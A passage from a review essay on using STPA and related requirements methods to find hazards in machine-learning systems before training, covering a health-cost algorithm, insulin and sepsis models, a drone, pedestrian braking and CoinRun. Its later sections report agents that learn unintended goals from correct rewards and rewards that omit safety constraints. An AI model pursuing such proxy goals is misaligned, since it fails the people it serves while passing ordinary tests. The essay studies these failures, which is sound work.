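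Jatho and colleagues believe that STPA could have revealed the need to check for racial and economic disparities in the Obermeyer case early in development, but they make this claim in a single sentence and don't work through the analysis. They also say that the results of an STPA depend heavily on the experts who take part, much more than in a conventional safety analysis. They credit their sociologist with improving both studies.

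### How much is hindsight?

Neither analysis is a blind test. Anyone who works through the cost algorithm today knows where to look, and Jatho and colleagues knew about the Obermeyer study and acknowledge that others had already found the mismatch in the drug score. They say the mismatch came up "immediately" in STPA, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research, but a problem is naturally quicker to find once it is known.

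The industry's history strengthens the objection. Companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all built algorithms that predicted cost, and academics described them in the literature on these programmes. These people weren't careless, and many of them knew a lot about health care. If the danger had been so easy to see, more of them would probably have acted on it.

Still, Obermeyer and colleagues write that researchers had known about the lower spending on equally sick Black patients "for at least two decades", and cite a book chapter from 1997. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a measure based on cost. If so, an STPA could have helped by bringing in someone who knew about the problem. Machine-learning engineers doing an STPA without such a person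 might well have produced the row for high need and low cost, and then dismissed it as ordinary error.

On the three questions, someone could have stated the hazard before training, since doing so required no knowledge of the trained model. The developers could also have removed most of it by changing the label, as the manufacturer's data show. Comparing the labels would not have required a finished model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a test that identified the least biased of the three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

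It is less certain whether STPA would have led an analyst there without hindsight. It would probably have exposed the gap between cost and need if the analyst had treated the developers as part of the system. But it would have taken someone who knew about access to care to recognise that the gap was large and fell mainly on Black patients. A blind test could settle this by comparing teams with and without such a person.

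## Three AI systems analysed with STPA during development

Hindsight is less of a problem when a system hasn't failed yet. In *From Silos to Systems* (October 2024, since revised), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three uses of AI, two of which were still research projects. No accident had shown them which hazards to look for, although critics had already written a good deal about the third use. They wanted to know whether STPA needs major changes to handle AI, and concluded that it needs only a few changes.

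### How the analysts worked

The first system predicts which preterm infants will develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that appears after the first week of life. It makes this prediction before a doctor suspects the infection. The second sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and no human approves them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The third is a class of tools, text-to-image models, which some film-makers use to draft storyboards.

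Rismani led all three analyses, following Leveson and Thomas's handbook, and the co-authors commented on them. For each system, Rismani drew three boundaries, each around a part of the system that its designers or users can control, and made a control diagram for each boundary.

| System | Main sources of information | The three boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | The developers' published paper; conversations with two people who built the model | Collecting and processing data; building and evaluating the model; clinical use |
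| Insulin dosing | Regular meetings with two reinforcement-learning researchers | Designing the dosing program; running it in the device; patient care |
| Storyboard images | Eight interviews with developers and evaluators; a workshop with 15 artists | Processing data; combining the model with its filters; use by a film-maker |

The insulin meetings ran from February to August 2023. Rismani and colleagues call them monthly in the paper and bi-weekly in its supplement.

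These analyses took place during development, but apparently not before training. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), whose insulin project the analysts cite, published their trained program in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* in January 2023, a month before the meetings began. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) had already tested their sepsis model in a simulation on past patients' data, described in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*. The model was running in "shadow mode", in which doctors don't act on its output. For the text-to-image tools, Rismani relied on a published description of how Google had prepared the data for Parti, a finished model. The analysts could still have influenced how people would use these systems, but the designers had already made many of the choices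 under analysis.

### The insulin system through the four steps

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that connects them. In the research project, the program is a reinforcement-learning agent.

The analysts began with ten stakeholders, from the patient to the provincial government that might subsidise the device. From these they derived four losses: death or injury, a worse quality of life, wasted effort and wasted money. When the device is running, the two hazards are that it may give the patient more or less insulin than needed at that moment.

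In the control diagram, the agent sets the amount and time of each dose, the pump delivers it, and the sensor monitors the patient's glucose and sends the readings to the agent. The patient has no direct way to send feedback to the agent or the pump, so someone about to go for a run, for example, couldn't signal this to the device.

In the third step, the analysts found 17 unsafe control actions. For example, the agent might set too large a dose or deliver it too late, the pump might not deliver it, or the sensor might report the wrong level. They then wrote seven loss scenarios to explain such errors. Five concern the sensor and the pump. The other two are poor design and training of the learning algorithm, and "improper design of the reward function".

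So the reward function is listed as a source of hazard, but the analysts didn't specify in this entry what could be wrong with it. They gave more detail when they drew the boundary around the design of the agent. In that analysis the developer is the controller, whose control actions include specifying the reward, building the training environment, choosing what the agent can observe, tuning its settings and deciding when to evaluate it. In one loss scenario, the reward favours quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health. In another, the training environment leaves out some groups of patients, and the agent doses them badly.

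The third boundary, patient care, adds people who could misuse a working device. A physician might prescribe it to an unsuitable patient, or a caregiver might misread an alert.

We can compare these entries with a real reward function. Basu and colleagues found no widely accepted reward for the task, so they designed their own. If glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200, the agent loses 100 points and the training episode ends. The agent loses one point if glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising, or above 150 and still climbing. The function also penalises large doses, because patients can become resistant to insulin.

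Readings of 69 and 201 therefore receive the same penalty, although very low glucose can kill within hours and moderately high glucose usually does its damage over years. If the agent has to risk one or the other, only the penalty for large doses pushes it towards high glucose, the safer error. This may matter little in a simulator, but the published STPA wouldn't reveal the problem, because the analysts linked both hazards to all four losses. If they had listed sudden death and slow damage as separate losses, they would have had a reason to ask for a larger penalty on low glucose.

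Basu and colleagues were mainly worried about what the agent observes. Insulin keeps working long after the injection, so an agent that sees only the current glucose level may give a second dose while the first is still taking effect. Their remedy is to also show the agent an estimate of the insulin still active:

e(t) = λ · e(t − 1) + a(t − 1)

Here a is the dose, e is the active amount, and λ is the fraction of e that remains from one step to the next. If λ is 0.5, a dose of 4 units counts as 4 at the next step, 2 at the step after that, and then 1.

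In STPA's terms, an agent without this estimate has a faulty process model. Rismani and colleagues include the omission of "key physiological indicators" among their loss scenarios for the design stage. However, Basu and colleagues had already found the problem through pharmacology and published their remedy. They report that most earlier researchers had treated the current glucose level as sufficient, so an STPA of one of those earlier projects would have been a better test.

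### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Across the three cases, Rismani and colleagues found three kinds of unsafe control action. The most common is functional, as when the pump releases too little insulin. A second kind comes from poor design decisions or misuse, such as setting the wrong threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images. The third comes from poor communication or coordination between teams.

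One of the design errors is especially relevant to alignment. The team preparing the sepsis data might include clinical variables that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as records of the tests doctors order and the antibiotics they often start. A model trained on these records could score well by detecting the doctors' suspicion. It would then miss the infants it was built to find, whom nobody suspects of having sepsis yet.

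The label would still mark these infants as having sepsis, so the objective is right and the model has learned the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization follows the same pattern, although a linear regression hardly has a goal. The analysts could name the misleading cue without examining a trained model, and the fix is simply to leave out the variables that depend on a doctor's suspicion. It is less clear that they found the problem because of STPA. Anyone trying to predict sepsis before doctors suspect it has an obvious reason to think of this, and Rismani learned about the project from its developers.

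The communication failures are further from what engineers usually test. In the text-to-image case, a company's responsible-AI team might tell the product team too late what to filter out of the training data. The product team also never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it may set the wrong constraints on the model. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal either problem.

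The sepsis case also shows how a hazard can depend on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the warning system, they are the controllers and its alarms are feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the system sits above them in the diagram and its alarms become control actions. A hospital can set this policy before it deploys the system.

In some of the loss scenarios for the text-to-image tools, the safeguards lag behind the product. A team reuses filter thresholds set for another purpose, or new filters are not ready in time for the launch. Filters could also fall behind if the model gained a new ability. Nobody can list in advance every ability a model might gain, but a company could require its engineers to recheck the filters whenever the model changes. This only helps if their tests reveal the new ability.

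### What PHASE changes, and what it can't reach

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for people with no training in system safety. It keeps STPA's four steps and most of its definitions. The largest change is in the first step, where PHASE directs analysts to consult published lists of social harms and to look beyond physical injury to losses such as those of privacy, justice and reputation. The handbook already allowed analysts to include such losses.

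PHASE also suggests where to draw boundaries in the development process and gives examples of what can count as a controller, a control action or feedback in machine learning. For the third step, it warns that developers revise their models rapidly and that some generative systems develop new capabilities, which may count as new control actions.

The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that some American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards include a training set that leaves out some racial groups and a model that predicts reoffending inaccurately. None directly concerns whether the data measure reoffending at all. Police records show who was arrested again, which isn't the same as who committed another crime. An analyst could put this problem under the hazard of low-quality data, but someone who follows the example closely might well miss the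 kind of error that spoiled the health-care algorithm.

PHASE also leaves out the writing of safety requirements, which it describes only briefly as the next stage. That is a significant omission for a developer, who needs to know what to change.

The paper reports a more basic limit. Developers control the data, the architecture and the evaluation, but not what the model learns, which they sometimes don't understand. This made it hard to draw a system boundary around the model itself. PHASE can therefore help developers examine the specification and how they train the model, but it gives them little help in checking whether the trained model meets the specification. Other researchers avoid part of this difficulty by starting their analysis from a trained agent.

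### A system that looks for risks in weekly reports

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises American space programmes, applied STPA to one of its own language-processing systems. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes how the system works. Managers write weekly reports about their customers, and one model marks paragraphs with negative sentiment as risks. A second model compares these paragraphs across customers. If two are at least 65 per cent similar, the system passes them to a human as a possible "enterprise risk", meaning one that affects several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base.

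The analysts listed four losses and eight hazards and drew 13 control structures. From these they derived 69 loss scenarios that begin with an unsafe control action and 86 in which something else goes wrong, such as a command that nobody carries out. They proposed over 100 mitigations.

These totals partly reflect the procedure. For instance, 39 scenarios come from applying the same three causes to each of the 13 control structures. Crombie and Byrne don't say how many of the 155 scenarios were new to the system's developers, or how many mitigations anyone adopted.

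Some of the results are specific enough to use. One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports, in which case even a perfect model would find nothing. The mitigation is to tell managers to emphasise negative items. Another hazard is too many false alarms, so the analysts require the developers to tune the model until it meets a set limit, and a reviewer can check whether it does.

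The system also uses negative sentiment as a proxy for risk, but a manager may describe a serious shortage in a neutral tone. The developers trained the sentiment model further on labelled reports, which may have reduced the problem. The closest hazard in the analysis is that flawed "model logic" misses a whole category of important risks. The proposed safeguard is a periodic review by the chief engineer's office, but the reviewers would have to discover the problem with the proxy themselves.

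Crombie and Byrne had also begun to analyse a second system, which would find faint objects in infrared images of space. They treated it as still in concept development, so it's a closer match for requirements-stage analysis. They report that STPA effectively found issues that could inform the design, and showed that developers need tools to help them study the system's monitors. But they focused on technical faults and gave less attention to the development process, where engineers would choose the training data and objective.

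### How good is the evidence?

Relying on a single lead analyst is a weakness, since the results of an STPA depend heavily on who does it. The insulin and sepsis studies also have no comparison method, so they can't show that STPA found more than an ordinary design review would have.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same text-to-image tools, used both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis. Across the three boundaries, the older method produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 for each method. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, especially those used by particular social groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams.

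This result is useful, but the same person led both analyses, so ideas could easily have passed from one to the other. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours per boundary, and none of the authors had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

Nobody has reported checking the predictions in these studies against later failures. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with the literature and consulted experts. These methods can confirm known hazards but are much less useful for new ones. The sepsis model's developers could run a better test by comparing its errors in shadow mode with the hazards that the analysts listed.

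### The three questions

An analyst could have identified most of these hazards before training, such as a badly designed reward, medical records that reveal a doctor's suspicion, or a calmly worded report of a serious risk. New capabilities are the exception, because an analyst can predict only that some will appear, not which ones.

Without hindsight, PHASE would probably lead an analyst to examine the reward, since it treats developers as controllers and their design choices as control actions. It is less likely to reveal what is wrong with a particular reward. In the insulin case, finding the flaw takes someone who knows how differently high and low glucose affect a patient. The analysts had an expert who had worked closely with physicians, yet their published loss scenarios are quite general.

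The answer to the third question depends on how specific the finding is. The sepsis developers could remove the variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion, and the insulin researchers could increase the penalty for low glucose. A warning about "improper design of the reward function" doesn't specify either change.

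## A delivery drone and a braking system analysed after training

Developers can get more specific findings by training the system first and seeing what it does wrong. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to reinforcement learning in this way and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. *From Failure to Alignment* introduces a requirements method called REAL, which also starts from observed failures, and applies it to a car's automatic brakes. Testing a trained system gives developers something definite to fix, but some of what these tests found was already in the written requirements, or easily could have been.

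### Mission phases instead of a control structure

STPA's second step is to draw the control structure. This is straightforward for a conventional drone, which has separate programs for perception, route planning and motor control that engineers can check one by one. A reinforcement-learning agent is a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into flight commands, so it has no internal controllers to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues add that examining every possible action in every possible state would quickly require too much computation to be feasible.

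The analysts divide the mission by time instead. The agent learns the whole mission with one reward, but they test it separately on three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They identified these phases from flights the agent had completed, so their version of the analysis needs a trained agent from the second step on.

They then apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to each phase. In obstacle avoidance, the agent might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there isn't one, react too late, or not turn away sharply enough. Anyone could have written these four entries before training, and the trained agent was needed only to find out which of them happened and how often.

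It's also doubtful that the diagram had to be dropped. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) used ordinary STPA on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that reinforcement-learning agents had been trained to fly. They assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and drew a diagram of what surrounded it, including the remote pilot, the limits on its commands and an automatic cut-off. The limiter capped each command separately, so the agent could still combine commands dangerously or swing the controls back and forth increasingly widely. The pilot could see that "autonomy mode" was on, but this didn't always mean that the agent was flying.

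Neither finding depends on what the agent had learned, so both could have been made before training. But the design was already fixed by the time they were made, and some of the repairs were "band-aids", so Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design. Their approach can't show whether the agent itself will keep clear of a tree, which is what Senczyszyn and colleagues wanted to know.

### The drone's requirements and its test flights

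The drone delivers packages in a forest. Its operating requirements are to fly no faster than 15 metres per second, deliver within 0.5 metres of the delivery point, and stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The first step of the analysis is the same as in ordinary STPA.

| Part of the analysis | Entries |
|---|---|
| Losses | Death or injury; damage to property; damage to the drone or its destruction; a failed mission |
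| Hazards | The drone comes too close to an obstacle; it doesn't reach its destination; it doesn't recover from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Constraints | The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles; if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision |

None of this requires a trained agent. *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, 2017) had already used STPA to derive safety requirements for a generic small drone, then checked how far 19 popular models met them.

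Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their agent for 20 million time steps. To test obstacle avoidance, they started the drone at a fixed distance from a tree, and it had to reach the same distance on the other side. They flew it 20 times in each condition. The last column of the table adds 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which the paper doesn't include.

| Wind | Successful flights | Success rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
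|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 4.5 m/s (light) | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 9 m/s (medium) | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 18 m/s (heavy) | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |

Twenty flights are enough to show that medium wind makes the drone perform much worse, since chance alone would very rarely produce a drop from 20 successes to 11. The difference between medium and heavy wind is only three flights, which is too small to show that heavy wind is worse. Twenty flights are also too few to detect rare failures reliably, because a drone that failed on one flight in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row.

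### Successful flights that broke the separation rule

In calm air with a single tree, every flight succeeded, but the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues don't say on how many flights this happened, or how close the drone came. They write that it did not lead to a loss scenario, but coming too close is the first hazard on their list. These flights counted as successes because the drone only had to get past the tree.

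The team did have a numerical version of the requirement, which it used to score the trained agent on this phase:

Penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

Here d_thresh is the minimum separation and d_lidar is the distance to the obstacle that the drone's laser sensor measures. If the drone passes 0.10 metres from a tree, the penalty is −5 × (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.25, or −3. It would be −5 at the moment of contact and zero at exactly 0.25 metres. (Presumably the formula applies only below the threshold, since the penalty would otherwise become a bonus.)

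The reward used in training is harder to reconstruct. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that it covered the mission's objectives and "basic safety constraints", but they don't print it. They derived it from two earlier projects on landing drones. One was by Jiang and Song (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for UAV Autonomous Landing on a Platform*, whose reward has roughly this form:

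score = −100 × distance − 10 × speed − control effort + landing bonus

reward = score now − score one step earlier

The formula has no term for obstacles, and Jiang and Song's simulated scene contained only a drone and a landing pad. The group behind the other project had published a similar system a year earlier, in *Autonomous Quadrotor Landing using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Polvara, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2017). They rewarded the drone for signalling arrival inside the target area and penalised it for doing so outside. A reward built from such parts would not include a term for separation unless someone added one.

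A drone could learn to fly too close to tree trunks under a reward like Jiang and Song's. Each metre of progress towards the target earns about 100 points by any route. In the delivery drone's training, a reward lost 1 per cent of its value for each step of delay, so a wide detour would slightly reduce the total. Passing 0.10 metres from a trunk would carry no penalty as long as the drone didn't hit it.

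After the tests, the team changed the reward to penalise the drone for coming too close. The first reward therefore probably had no such penalty, or one too weak to matter. In either case the requirement was right but the reward did not enforce it, which is specification misalignment. Comparing the list of two constraints with the terms of the reward was enough to find this fault, whereas finding the one in the health-care algorithm required knowledge of unequal access to care.

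The sources conflict on whether the drone kept its minimum separation in the baseline condition. The slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, September 2025) reported that it did. The 2026 paper is probably more reliable, because it mentions the breach twice, the second time as the reason for changing the reward. The two accounts may also describe different training runs.

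Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the original agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those it was trained on. This is hard to accept, because the agent broke their first constraint in calm air and failed one flight in 20 at the top of that wind range. They could have argued that 0.25 metres was stricter than necessary and relaxed the requirement, but they kept it.

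### The wind failures

The wind failures have a different cause. The team concluded that training had exposed the agent to too little disturbance. In medium wind, the drone mostly failed by correcting its course too weakly or too strongly. Nothing suggests that it had learned to pursue some other goal, so this is a lack of skill at flying in wind rather than goal misgeneralization.

An analyst could have predicted before training that wind might push a drone into a tree. Analysts using the method are supposed to test a standard set of disturbances, which includes wind of up to 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second). The drone's operating requirements set limits on speed, separation and delivery accuracy, but not on wind. With a wind limit, the team would have known what range of wind to include in training.

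Test flights were needed to find that performance would collapse at a wind speed somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, because nobody could have worked that out from the requirements. The flights may also have included conditions that no agent could handle, since the strongest wind was faster than the drone's speed limit.

The team added a training stage of 3 million steps at each wind level. The paper omits the results of retraining "due to space constraints". The earlier slides give only one result, a rise in the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent once training included wind. The slides label this wind "heavy", but the paper's 55 per cent figure is for medium wind. Neither document shows whether the new penalty made the drone keep its distance.

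### When the reward does include the requirement

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that includes the check the drone project seems to have lacked. Engineers set the safety requirements before training, then consider whether any would be difficult to put into the reward. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions. The engineers noticed that the last two requirements conflict with reaching the goal and warned the developers, who then included a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

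The vehicle passed the general tests. It reached the goal on 60.8 per cent of missions, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided on 5.4 per cent. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. In these trials the vehicle reached the goal 57.6 per cent of the time, a drop that could easily be chance in a sample this size. Its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, which was over the limit.

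The earlier pass also doesn't show that the vehicle met the requirement. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps on any mission, but the testers compared that limit with an average. If the average is 15.5, quite a few missions may have gone over 20. Developers therefore need tests that match the requirement as well as a penalty in the reward.

### REAL and the braking system

In REAL, each failure is a counterexample to Zave and Jackson's relation. Engineers first write a grammar of possible scenarios, covering who is crossing the road, how they move and what surrounds them. A search program combines these elements and runs the results in a driving simulator to find cases where the car breaks a requirement. The engineers discard unrealistic cases and group the rest into "obstacles", which are conditions that prevent a goal from being met, such as a pedestrian who appears too small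 in the camera image. They then change the training data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirements, and begin again.

In the experiment, the neural network YOLOv5 was used to detect pedestrians, and ordinary code applied the brakes when it found one. The network had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In 25 baseline runs, it was unreliable at detecting both adults and children. When the researchers held weather and clothing contrast fixed, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, but detected adults much more reliably. Further experiments varied distance, direction and clothing in 15 runs per setting, and fog in five runs each for adults and children.

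The researchers then tried five repairs.

| Repair | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Precision score up from 0.47 to 0.55; processing 28% slower; late braking at short distances |
| More training, on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions with children down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog up from 0% to 100% |
| More training, on 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures continued |
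| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit limits on visibility, processing time and confidence | No separate test |

The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to its slower processing, but the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about two centimetres in that time, so the late braking probably had another cause. The partial-braking rule is attractive because it needs no retraining, but a car that brakes at 30 per cent confidence will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the paper doesn't report how often.

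It attributes the failures with children to a lack of small pedestrians in the training data. An older project, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), casts some doubt on this. Its pedestrian-braking system used the smaller version of the same network in another simulator. The developers trained the system only on adult figures and kept every image of a child for the final tests, yet it detected 99.4 per cent of the children within 80 metres. Although conditions were easy, with clear daylight and an empty country road, a network can evidently learn to detect children without any in its training data. The network in the REAL experiment had been trained on photographs and had trouble even with simulated adults, so the 1,000 simulated examples may have helped partly by adapting it to the simulator.

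The SMIRK project is also evidence that the need to detect children can be recognised without a simulated collision. Reviewers who inspected its requirements document added that the system must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size". A first version of the system existed by then, but the new requirement came from reading the document rather than from a failed test. The project's data requirements also called for fair representation by age. Children made up an eighth of the whole data set, which seems to satisfy this, but none of them were in the part used for training. The omission did no harm, but it resembles the drone case, where a written requirement had too little influence on training.

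REAL's contribution is hard to judge. No real stakeholders took part, the researchers grouped the failures mostly by hand, and they didn't compare REAL with any other process. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate REAL's effect from the effect of standard repairs such as further training. Even without REAL, a tester who saw a car hit every simulated child would probably have tried more training on children.

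### What could have come before training

On the first of the three questions, people could have stated all the main hazards before training, and had already stated the drone's most important one. Only testing could reveal the wind speed at which the drone began to fail, or how much confidence the network would assign to a small figure in fog.

The second question is whether the methods would have led an analyst to these problems at that stage. *RL-STPA* has no step for comparing the constraints with the reward before training, so it found the missing penalty only after 20 million training steps. Ordinary STPA doesn't prescribe that comparison either, although an analyst who includes the developers in the control structure, as PHASE recommends, has a good reason to make it. The unsafe control action would be the developers specifying a reward with no penalty for coming within 0.25 metres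 of an obstacle. REAL could be more useful before training than it was in the experiment. Its grammar already lists pedestrian size and weather, which developers could use to choose the training data as well as to look for failures afterwards.

On the third question, more examples of children removed the collisions in the simulator, and training in wind seems to have helped the drone. The reward could have included the separation penalty from the start, since the requirement already specified the distance. The team hasn't published the separation distances after retraining, so whether the penalty would have worked is still unknown.

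## A game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

The drone's reward seems to have left out something in its requirements, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, the best known of which uses a simple video game called CoinRun. This case is harder for requirements analysis because the mistake was in the training levels rather than the objective, though it was visible before anyone trained an agent on them.

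### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some of them and test it on others.

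Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going to the end had always earned the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also repeated the experiment, and its agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

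The remedy was a surprisingly small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of them (about 2,000 of 100,000), agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. A maze game needed a larger change. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

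### How a correct reward allows a wrong goal

When two goals fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and partly on which patterns that kind of network learns most easily. Shah and colleagues conclude that a correct specification doesn't ensure that a model learns the correct goal.

They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant looks for any weights that reproduce her choices, and happens to find 1, −5 and 2. These are the flights on one of the two occasions it learns from:

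| Flight | Cost | Stops | Time | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | Night | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Night | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | Day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's chosen flight first on both occasions. Every flight she rejected had a stop, so her dislike of stops is enough to explain all her choices. When the assistant later chooses between two non-stop flights, it will book the expensive night flight.

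Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a mere lack of skill. The model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. The drone that couldn't hold its course in wind fails this test. Langosco and colleagues have a more mathematical definition, in which the reward in the new situation is low and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

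Here τ is the path the agent takes, p_agt is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a goal, and p_dev is the probability if it is following fixed rules without a goal. In a small grid world, comparing the two probabilities correctly classified paths to the goal's old position as goal-directed and mostly random wandering as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

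Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem, because developers usually test a model on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A CoinRun agent could pass a million new levels with the coin at the end. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on such a test. The researchers retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records with only arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). In every application they studied, the models did equally well on the ordinary test but behaved differently on "stress tests", which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour.

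D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the misleading cue improves the score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model that relies on the ink does better on the training data than one that uses only the skin. In CoinRun, an agent that goes for the coin earns as much reward as one that goes to the end of the level, so developers can correct the goal without lowering training performance.

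*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the argument. If the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in other situations. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

### An STPA of the training levels

An analyst applying STPA to CoinRun could list "the player finishes without the coin" as the loss and "the agent passes a coin it could have reached" as the hazard. If the control structure includes the developers, supplying training levels is one of their control actions. All four types of unsafe control action then apply, and for each one there is an experiment in which something similar happened. (This is an exercise done with hindsight.)

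| How the supply of levels can be unsafe | What happened in training | What the agent did later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't supply a level that is needed | No level had the coin away from the end | It ran past the coin |
| They supply misleading levels | Keys were always scarcer than the chests they opened | It hoarded keys when keys were plentiful |
| They supply the right levels too late | The agent had already learned another goal | It kept some of the old goal |
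| Each level stops too soon | Play ended while monsters were still around | It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |

The keys and chests come from another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The monsters are from Shah and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when a monster caught it. An agent trained on games of 25 steps rarely saw a world without monsters, and it later collected shields when it could have collected apples. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this.

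Given the table, developers can ask which features are the same in every training level or always occur together. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, beside a wall, and at the end of the level. An analyst can learn this from a description of the game. The 2018 paper includes the coin's position when it states the goal, which is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". The game's designers had no reason to worry that the coin was always in the same place, because they tested their agents on levels of the same kind.

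Some people predicted failures like these from a description. Langosco and colleagues took the idea for keys and chests from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett, and the idea for the maze from a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger. These predictions are better evidence than an analysis written afterwards, but Barnett and Hubinger were both designing games in which an agent would go wrong. Creating a coincidence is easier than noticing one in a system that somebody else built to work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to produce failures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

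Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody designed. Researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, sometimes alongside a partner that already knew the order. When they paired the agent with a partner that took a wrong order, it followed the partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own losses. An analyst could have noticed beforehand that the partner was always right in training.

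But no analyst could list every feature that stays the same during training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants because its user always met friends there. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training data, as were the absence of a world war and the ready supply of clean water. STPA helps by limiting the search to features that bear on a listed hazard, but analysts still have to think of those features themselves.

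### Which goal will the agent learn?

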